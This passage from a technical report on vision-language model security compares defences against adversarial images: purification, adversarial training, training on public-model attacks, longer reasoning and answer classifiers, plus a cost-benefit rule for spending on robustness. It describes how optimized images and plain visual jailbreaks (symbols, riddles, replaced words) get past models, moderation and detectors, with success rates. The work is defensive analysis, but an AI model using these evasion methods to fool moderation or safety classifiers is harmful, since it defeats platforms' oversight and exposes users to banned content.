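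| Cleaning step | VISTA on GPT-4o | VISTA on GPT-5 | IAU-FOA, six models | M-Attack-V2, same six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 85.5% | 63.8% |
| JPEG compression (quality 70 or 75) | 92% | 92% | 80.3% | 55.7% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | not tested | not tested | 77.8% | 50.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% | 60.5% | 34.3% |
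| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% | not tested | not tested |
| Total-variation smoothing | not tested | not tested | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend (learned compression) | not tested | not tested | 61.8% | 37.0% |
| DISCO (learned reconstruction) | not tested | not tested | 58.7% | 29.7% |

JPEG compression barely helps, and the stronger attacks still succeed more than half the time against even the best of these cleaning steps. A better attack can also cancel out most of the benefit of cleaning. IAU-FOA succeeded almost as often against DISCO as M-Attack-V2 did against no defence.

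Diffusion purification works much better at high strength. It adds random noise to a picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, which should remove the attacker's changes too. Zhao and colleagues tested it on three older models, with M-Attack-V2 at a perturbation budget of 16:

| Cleaning step | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
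| JPEG compression (quality 75) | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Purification, 25 noise steps | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Purification, 75 noise steps | 7% | 6% | 8% |

With the noise schedule such models commonly use, 25 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 12 levels per pixel value, and 75 steps add about 32. The attack changes each value by at most 16 levels, so 25 steps leave much of its pattern intact, while 75 steps hide it along with any real detail that is equally faint.

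Zhao and colleagues say that the stronger setting comes close to regenerating the image. They don't report how well the models describe ordinary pictures after this treatment. A photograph of a dog would probably remain recognizable, but the image generator could replace small print on an invoice with plausible but incorrect letters.

None of these attacks was adaptive, since the researchers made the images without taking the cleaning into account. An attacker who knows the cleaning step $g$ can include it in the optimization. If $g$ has no useful gradient, the attacker can run it normally but treat it as doing nothing when computing the gradient:

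$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u L(u)\,\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

If the cleaning is random, the attacker averages over many runs. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used these two techniques against a collection of defences that included JPEG compression, reduced colour levels and total-variation smoothing, all listed in the first table. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero against the strongest defence in the collection.

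Purification has worked better, though not as well as its inventors first reported. In the original evaluation, a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by purification was about 70% accurate under attack. In 2023, Lee and Kim attacked it with gradients computed through the purification process, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

An attacker who lacks the closed model's weights would have to adapt the attack on surrogate models. This seems feasible, because the best transfer attacks already average over random crops, and adding compression or purification takes only more computing time. The attacker also doesn't need to know which step a provider uses. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 of their images by hand to the ordinary web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose image processing is secret, and 92% worked. The attack averaged 79% in the main tests, so they may have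 chosen images that had already worked. Still, the result suggests that the processing in those products did little to stop the attack.

### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness itself. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The inner maximum is an attack on the current weights. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model still answers correctly under that attack. Because the attack changes as the weights change, the model trains against an attacker who always knows its latest version.

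Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues adapted this to VLMs in *Robust CLIP* (2024), the source of the hardened FARE encoder that an earlier section mentioned as a useful surrogate. They train an encoder $E$ to give an attacked picture the same vectors that the original encoder $E_0$ gives the clean one:

$$\min_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\;\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \lVert E(x+\delta) - E_0(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

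Training the new encoder takes no labels or captions. Its vectors stay close to the old encoder's, so a developer can put it into an existing VLM without retraining the connector or the language model.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 with full access to its weights. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model's caption score fell from 115.5 to about 4 at a budget of 2 and about 3 at a budget of 4. With an encoder hardened at a budget of 4, the score fell from 102.4 to about 57 and 41 at the same budgets. Attacks meant to make the model write a chosen text always worked with the ordinary encoder and almost always failed with the hardened one.

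In ordinary use, the defence lowered the model's caption score by 11% and its accuracy on questions about text in pictures from about 37% to 28%. A company that uses its model to read receipts would notice the drop in accuracy.

The choice of attack also affects these results. Mei and colleagues' encoder-only attack, described earlier, left the same hardened model with a score of 49 at a budget of 8. Schlarmann and colleagues used the gradient of the whole model and lowered the score to 41 at a budget of 4. Testing only the encoder attack would have overstated the model's robustness.

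Hardening an existing encoder takes fairly little compute. Each update requires generating an attack first, so with ten attack steps it takes about eleven times as much compute as an ordinary training update. But Schlarmann and colleagues went through ImageNet's 1.28 million images only twice, which is equivalent to ordinary training on about 28 million images. The original CLIP training went through 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion in total, so hardening added roughly 0.2% to the training compute.

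Later projects relied on larger-scale training and achieved greater robustness. *Double Visual Defense* (Zeyu Wang et al., 2025) trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on attacked images, using web-scale data, then used attacked images again while training the full VLM to follow instructions. It reports accuracy under attack about 20% higher on ImageNet than the best earlier models, and a gain of about 30% in captioning. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik et al., 2025) avoided most of that training by building VLMs around encoders that other researchers had already trained on attacked images at large scale. It reports twice the robustness of earlier methods in captioning and 1.5 times in question answering.

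Most of this work uses budgets of 2 to 8 levels for training and testing, while the attacks on closed models use 16. In a linear model, an attack at 16 moves the output four times as far as one at 4, and the training objective doesn't require the encoder to withstand that. Training at 16 is possible in principle, but the encoder would have to ignore any detail that a change of 16 levels could create or erase, which would probably reduce ordinary accuracy much more than training at smaller budgets does.

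Attackers who rely on transfer already do badly at the budgets where hardened encoders are strongest. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reduced VISTA's budget from 16 to 4, its success rate fell to 26% on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. While the weights stay secret, an encoder hardened at a budget of 4 mostly guards against attacks that would have failed anyway. It becomes much more valuable after a leak, because an attacker with the encoder's weights can ruin an ordinary model's descriptions with changes of only 2 levels.

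A hardened encoder may still weaken transfer attacks at larger budgets, but mainly those built on ordinary encoders. Images that Mei and colleagues built on one hardened encoder also degraded a model that used a different hardened encoder.

The guarantee matters less for jailbreak images, because an attacker can change them by any amount. Malik and colleagues report an improvement of more than 10% against jailbreak attacks, so robust encoders seem to help somewhat even against changes larger than those they were trained to resist. They are useful as an extra obstacle, but a developer couldn't rely on them alone.

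### Training only against public models

A developer who expects to keep the weights secret can train against a weaker attacker. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues proposed this in *PubDef: Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023). They assume that attackers will build their images on models anyone can download, so they train on exactly those images. In simplified form, the objective is

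$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_s,\, y)\right]$$

where $\delta_s$ is an attack computed on public model $s$. Unlike the perturbation in adversarial training, $\delta_s$ doesn't depend on the developer's own weights. The developer can make the attacked pictures once and reuse them throughout training. If each update uses one clean and one attacked copy of a picture, it costs about twice as much as ordinary training instead of eleven times.

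The defence also reduces ordinary accuracy much less. On ImageNet, the defended classifier scored 78% on clean pictures, against 80% for an undefended one. Under the strongest transfer attack it scored 62%, while the best conventionally hardened classifier scored 36%. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the defence on three image datasets with 24 public models and 11 attack methods. They had trained on only a few of those models, so the protection extended to surrogates not used in training.

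Training a model against other models' weaknesses does little to remove its own, so this defence doesn't stop an attacker who knows the weights, and its designers didn't intend it to. After a leak, the attacker can compute the exact gradient and will probably succeed about as easily as on an undefended model. A developer who chooses this approach gives up robustness after a leak in exchange for better protection and accuracy before one.

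New surrogates and new attack methods could also weaken this defence. The public models of 2023 were mostly classifiers, but an attacker can now combine CLIP encoders with small open VLMs. A model trained on images from older attacks might resist M-Attack-V2 much better than it resists the newer IAU-FOA. GPT-5.6 Sol showed this pattern, although its resistance may have other causes. A developer would have to keep adding images from new attacks to the training data.

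This kind of training is useful against images designed to make a model misperceive what they show, which transfer well between models. It is less useful against jailbreak images, which so far hardly transfer to the strongest closed models.

### Letting the model think for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a provider can let them write more. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested whether this makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, using a range of attacks, most of them in text. In many cases the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any training against the attack. There were exceptions, particularly where it was unclear whether a request broke the rules.

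In one of its image tests, the study gave o1 models the pictures that Dong and colleagues had made in 2023 to fool Bard. The models identified more of the altered objects when they reasoned for longer. This is limited evidence, because nobody had optimized those pictures against o1 and the method behind them is now among the weakest. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, that method made GPT-5 give the attacker's chosen description in only 6% to 8% of attempts, whatever the reasoning setting.

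Stronger attacks give a much less encouraging result:

| Model and attack | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, M-Attack-V2 | 100% (low) | 99% (high) |
| GPT-5, M-Attack | 98% (low) | 93% (high) |
| GPT-5.5, O-Attack | 64% (none) | 70% (high) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA without queries | 64% (standard) | 60% (extended) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, FOA-Attack | 20% (standard) | 13% (extended) |

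Except for the O-Attack row, each rate comes from about 100 pictures, so differences of a few points could be chance. Nie and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort is not a reliable defence and can strengthen the attack. M-Attack-V2 also succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasons.

OpenAI's findings are compatible with these because the attacks interfere at different points. A text attacker tries to persuade a model to break its rules, and more reasoning gives the model more chances to detect the attempt. In a misperception attack, the language model receives visual tokens that already represent the wrong scene, and more reasoning can't recover details those tokens no longer contain. Cropping the image supplies new tokens, but the attacker has optimized the image so that the attack still works on random crops.

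If the tokens keep some trace of the original image, a model could in principle detect the conflict and report that the picture looks altered, as o3 nearly did in the earlier example. Training models to report such conflicts might be more useful than giving them more reasoning time.

Extra reasoning is more likely to help against jailbreak images, because the harmful request is usually stated in plain words that the model can reason about directly. OpenAI's text results make this plausible, but the study did not test it with images optimized against a reasoning model's own weights.

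### Checking requests, pictures and answers

A provider can also run a separate classifier on the model's inputs or outputs. This works well against jailbreak images because the attacker usually asks for something harmful in ordinary language, and a successful answer contains the harmful material. A text-only classifier doesn't process the optimized pixels, so they can't fool it directly.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested text classifiers of this type at Anthropic. A version of Claude answered 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts without classifiers, and 4.4% with classifiers on both requests and answers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computing power.

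Those attempts didn't adapt to the defence. In a public challenge that followed, participants could keep trying against the live classifiers, and one eventually found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. In most attempts, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks also got past the text filters they tested. An output check can therefore be beaten, but the image must make the model write an answer that is useful to the attacker and looks harmless to the classifier, for example by putting it into code. That is harder than getting the model to begin with "Sure", which is roughly all that some image jailbreaks have been shown to do.

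A classifier that sees only the text can miss requests that are harmful because of the picture. If somebody uploads a photograph of two chemicals and asks how to combine them, the words alone may look harmless. Giving the classifier the picture would solve this problem, but an attacker could then optimize the picture against the classifier as well.

An output check that reads only text can't stop a misperception attack. If a moderation model describes an extremist poster as "a landscape with hills", the description breaks no rule. Detecting the error requires comparing the description with the image, and the same image may also mislead the checker.

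Zhao and colleagues' results show that using a second model to check the first may add little protection. On 100 pairs of pictures, M-Attack-V2 fooled GPT-6 Astra 60 times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 97 times. If a platform had used Claude to check Astra's descriptions of those images, Claude could have caught at most three of the 60 errors, because it resisted the attack on only three images. With the roles reversed, Astra could have caught between 37 and 40 of Claude's 97 errors. A second model helps only when it resists images that fool the first, and an attacker who knows about it can add surrogate models similar to it.

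A provider could instead check uploads for signs of tampering, whatever the picture shows. But nearly all uploads are genuine. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people spotted 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the untouched ones. If a detector did as well on a million uploads, 100 of them attacks, it would catch 42 attacks and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

Software may do better than people on images from known attacks. But an attacker who has the detector, or a good substitute for it, can optimize the image to pass both:

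$$\min_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

where $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give it. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this type in 2017 to get past ten published detectors, several of which had looked nearly perfect against attackers who didn't know they were there.

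## How much to spend on image robustness

Making a VLM resist image attacks takes computing power and staff time, and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Security researchers disagree about when this is worth the expense. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use the easiest method that works, so companies should defend against the attacks they are most likely to face. On that view, companies should spend little on defending against optimized images while simpler tricks succeed. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Following that advice fully for a closed VLM would mean building it as if the weights were already public, because secrecy can end without warning.

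### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The researchers then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that steal passwords), which relies on several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 screenshots. Two of them reviewed half of these screenshots, stopping when they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to evade it. The tricks were simple: 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped the image and 16 left the name out.

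The researchers think it unlikely that anyone used gradients to make these pages, but they acknowledge that an optimized image is extremely hard to tell from a lucky guess. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A well-optimized image would probably never have reached the researchers, because it would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless.

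Their description of Facebook's spam defenses shows why fooling a model is often only part of an attacker's problem. A spam post must pass checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before a classifier judges its content. The automation check stops attacks that rely on rapid repeated queries, and a blocked attacker usually can't tell which check caught them.

Microsoft's red team, which looks for security weaknesses in AI products, reached a similar view after testing 100 of them. Willison reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the attacks the team had tried on older classifiers matter less against language models than straightforward attacks through the prompt. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues for spending nothing on defenses against gradient attacks in network intrusion detection,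 partly because outsiders can't query such systems. That reasoning applies poorly to VLMs, because anyone can pay to query them and attackers can imitate them with open encoders.

### The case for preparing anyway

The easiest route for an attacker can change quickly. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that optimization "is not the expensive part" of such an attack, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature. Researchers have since done much of the engineering for misperception images, which now take only minutes to make.

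Attackers can also optimize without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, ends with the hope that future defences will not rely on methods that only stop gradient-based attacks, and withholding weights is arguably such a method.

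Nor can a developer safely wait for a leak before acting, since it may not notice the theft for years.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that an attacker usually has to break into a company's computers to get its model's weights, and can then often do the same harm more simply. For example, an intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of altering the scan. They put the probability of an attack with full knowledge of the model at roughly zero for an average company, and regard a robust model as a second line of defence. Schneier (2023) likewise wrote in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that the security of machine learning depends largely on conventional computer security.

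This argument is stronger for a company that runs its own model than for one that rents a VLM. Someone who steals a VLM's weights has broken into the developer's servers, but not into the platforms that use the model, so an optimized image may still be the easiest way to deceive those platforms. Raff and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding that attackers with realistic partial knowledge succeed at most 33% of the time, but the best misperception attacks of 2026 succeed far more often on closed VLMs.

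They make two exceptions, recommending robust models after a theft and for products that customers can take apart on their own computers. They also expect that if companies fix only their ordinary weaknesses, attacks on the models will eventually become the easiest ones left.

One reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues accepted defences against attackers who can only query a model, but objected to "defenses that only work because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing". The researchers replied that protection against every attacker would be better, but a defence against the most likely attackers still has value. PubDef, which trains a model on attacks built from public models, is one such defence.

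### Jailbreaks that need no optimization

An attacker who wants a model to comply with a harmful request has cheaper options than adjusting pixels. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested four ways to convey such a request in ordinary-looking pictures:

- symbols, with a legend that gives their meanings;
- a photograph in which a harmless object replaces a dangerous one, while the scene still suggests the original;
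- a book cover, poster or sign on which a harmless word replaces a dangerous one;
- picture riddles whose answers are the missing words.

None of these attacks requires the model's weights, or even a surrogate model. The researchers started from 159 harmful requests in the HarmBench collection and made up to five attempts at each. Three language models judged the answers, and an answer had to contain clear, useful information to count as a success. The last column shows the best result from text-only versions of the attacks.

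| Model | Symbols | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddles | Best text-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 4.1% | 12.9% | 13.8% | 39.6% (riddles) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 52.2% | 89.3% (code words) |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 13.2% | 24.5% (riddles) |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 35.6% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 86.8% (code words) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 41.1% | 58.1% | 38.4% | 84.9% (code words) |
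| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% | 45.6% | 48.6% | 6.3% | 19.0% (replaced words) |

(A riddle attack counted as successful if any combination of the candidate riddles worked, which could mean more than five attempts.)

The symbols' success rate was often much lower with a single attempt. It was 15.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.8% with GPT-5.2, but 90.6% with Gemini 3 Flash.

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically protect a model against pictures. Their clearest example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which complied with 40.9% of requests in symbols but 10.7% of those in written code words. But an attacker would compare the best picture attack with the best text attack. Written riddles did almost as well as the best picture attack on Haiku and better than every picture attack on GPT-5.2. Picture attacks had a large lead only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the study reports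 no result with written riddles.

The successes also differ in how much harm they could do. By the paper's breakdown, 11 of the 13 requests in symbols that GPT-5.2 answered were for misinformation, and none of the four picture attacks got it to answer a request about chemical or biological weapons. One answer that the judges counted as full compliance lists common tools for collecting email addresses from websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 26% of the requests in symbols about chemical and biological weapons and 73% of those about cybercrime.

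Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood the picture riddles in 68% of attempts and refused in only 26%. Many of the attacks failed because the model was confused, so they may become stronger as models get better at solving puzzles.

In the tests described earlier, optimized images added at most a few answers per hundred requests on GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet models. Those tests used different models and requests, but plain tricks currently look like the better way to jailbreak a closed model. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does call such methods resource-intensive, because people or helper models have to produce the pictures. Azulay and colleagues planned 924 base pictures for the replaced-word attack alone, though someone with a single request would need only a few.

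A classifier that reads the model's answers can catch these attacks without analyzing the image. Azulay and colleagues tested one with 0.6 billion weights, tiny by current standards. It flagged most of the harmful answers to the symbol attack ("the vast majority", according to the lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*) and rarely flagged refusals. But the attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, and adaptive attackers have beaten similar filters.

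### A spending rule

A developer can compare possible defences with a simple rule. Let $N$ be the number of attempted attacks over some period, $H$ the average harm from a successful one, and $S$ the success rate of the attacker's best method. A defence that costs $C$ over the same period is worth buying if

$$C < N\,(S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}})\,H$$

Any extra mistakes on ordinary pictures count against a defense. Because $S$ is the success rate of the best available attack, weakening an attack that was already worse than another does not change $S$.

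Suppose, using invented numbers, that optimized images jailbreak a chatbot in 2% of attempts and plain visual tricks do so in 20%. A hardened encoder that stopped every optimized image would not help against attackers who choose the more successful method, because visual tricks would still work 20% of the time. A classifier on the chatbot's answers that cut the success rate of both methods to 5% or less would lower those attackers' success rate by at least 15 points. If they made 1,000 attempts and each success caused $100 of harm, the developer could justify spending up to $15,000 on the classifier.

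Suppose optimized images get past a moderation system in 60% of attempts, and a hardened encoder would reduce that to 30%. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and each success causes $100 of harm, spending up to $30,000 on the encoder is justified. But if blurring or cropping a picture worked half the time, attackers would switch to that. Their success rate would fall only from 60% to 50%, and the encoder would be worth at most $10,000.

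Repeated attempts can shrink the benefit further. Suppose attackers have 200 banned pictures and try each up to five times, with the same independent chance of success each time. At 60% per attempt, 99% of the pictures eventually get through, and at 30%, 83% do. If each picture that gets through causes harm once, the encoder prevents only about $3,200 of harm. Limiting repeated uploads would make the encoder more valuable.

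Attackers may also not prefer the method with the highest success rate. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams disguised phishing pages to evade seven detectors. One person succeeded in 12 days with 608 queries, while the winning pair used 320 queries but finished on day 42. Which approach cost less depends on the price of a query and of a day's work. A defender should therefore use the success rate of whichever method gives attackers the most for their effort.

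#### Including a possible leak

If $q$ is the share of the period during which an attacker has the current weights, the right-hand side of the rule becomes

$$N H \left[(1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{secret}} + q\,\Delta_{\text{leaked}}\right]$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall in the best success rate. The previous example of a 5% yearly chance of a leak gave an expected exposure of 36 days in two years, so $q$ is about 0.05. Suppose that with the chatbot's weights, optimized images would succeed 90% of the time on an ordinary encoder and 50% on a hardened one. The encoder gains nothing before a leak and 40 points after it, an average of 2 points. At the same invented volume and harm, it is now worth about $2,000, and more if a leak attracts more attackers.

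The two groups of researchers therefore disagree partly about the size of $q$. Raff and colleagues would set it near zero for most companies. A developer whose weights many governments want would have reason to set it higher.

#### Lost accuracy

Raff and colleagues derive a break-even point for the accuracy that hardening costs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than ordinary ones. Ignoring training costs, and if all mistakes cost the same, hardening pays when

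$$z < pA$$

If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. In the previous section, hardening lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures from about 37% to 28%. By this rule, attacks would have to make up 24% of its inputs to justify that loss.

If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

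$$z < \frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}$$

When $k$ is 100, the hardened LLaVA breaks even when only about 0.3% of inputs are attacks. The decision can therefore depend more on how harmful an attack is than on how common attacks are.

A company can estimate the maximum share of banned images among the uploads its moderation model passes. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions. If reviewers examined 3,000 randomly chosen uploads that the model had passed and found no banned content, the company could be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of passed uploads were banned. Out of a million passed uploads, nearly 1,000 could still be banned images. The reviewers wouldn't need to notice altered pixels, because the banned content would still be visible to them.

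### Four deployments

These priorities are judgements based on the evidence so far:

| Deployment | Main danger | What to buy first | First priority after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Compliance with harmful requests | Classifier on answers | Still the classifier, then new weights |
| Agent that reads strangers' images | Hidden instructions and false facts | User approval of costly actions | Still approval, then a hardened encoder |
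| Moderation service | Misperception | Training on attacks from public models, plus human audits | Adversarially trained encoder |
| Private fine-tune of an open model | Depends on who can upload | Hardened encoder, if strangers can | Little change |

For a consumer chatbot, a classifier that checks the chatbot's answers works against plain tricks, optimized images and text jailbreaks. Azulay and colleagues also recommend adding visual jailbreaks to safety training, which would be sensible to fund second. If the model's weights leaked, optimized images could become the attacker's best method. The classifier would still help more than a hardened encoder, unless the classifier's weights had leaked too.

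Attackers who can show an agent an image may also control the text on the page. In shopping tests by Wu and colleagues, instructions written in the product listing worked more often than an altered photograph, so a seller who can edit the text has little need for an optimized image. Defending against written instructions therefore takes priority over image robustness, unless the attacker controls only the picture.

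Asking the user to approve purchases and payments reduces the harm from both. Raff and colleagues describe a similar choice at a Chinese tax office, where criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million. They suggest registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys, which would make the face check less important. A shopping agent should show the user the original product photograph before approval, because a description from a deceived agent would repeat the error. Showing the photograph matters even more after a leak, when attackers could create false details with changes too small to notice, and the developer should also harden the encoder at that point.

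The case for spending on image robustness is strongest for a moderation service. In Nie and colleagues' test, O-Attack raised the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 missed from 24% to 91%. Perfect protection against optimized images would therefore lower attackers' best success rate by at most 67 points, because GPT-5.5 would still miss 24% of unaltered unsafe pictures. At the invented volume and harm above, this protection would be worth up to $67,000.

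While the weights stay secret, training on attacks made with public models should give the most protection for the accuracy lost. After a leak, an adversarially trained encoder becomes the better choice. A platform that rents its moderation model can't retrain it, so it would have to rely on human audits, account limits and comparison with known banned pictures.

A company that privately fine-tunes an open model is already almost as exposed as if its weights had leaked, because attackers can download a very similar model. Whether that matters depends on who can upload images. If only a hospital's own staff can, attacks may be too rare to justify spending on image robustness. If the public can, a hardened version of the model's encoder is a relatively cheap first step, provided that someone has published a compatible one. If the company is concerned that the model will comply with harmful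 requests, it should also add a classifier that checks the answers. A leak of the private weights would make attacks somewhat more reliable but wouldn't change these priorities.

Customers of a closed model can't measure how much a leak of the weights would help attackers, because only the developer can test attacks that use the real weights. The developer could publish the results in its system card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. To apply the spending rule, customers would need the success rates of optimized images made with and without the weights, reported separately for compliance and misperception. They would also need the perturbation budget, the number of attempts, and the success rate of plain visual tricks on the same requests.
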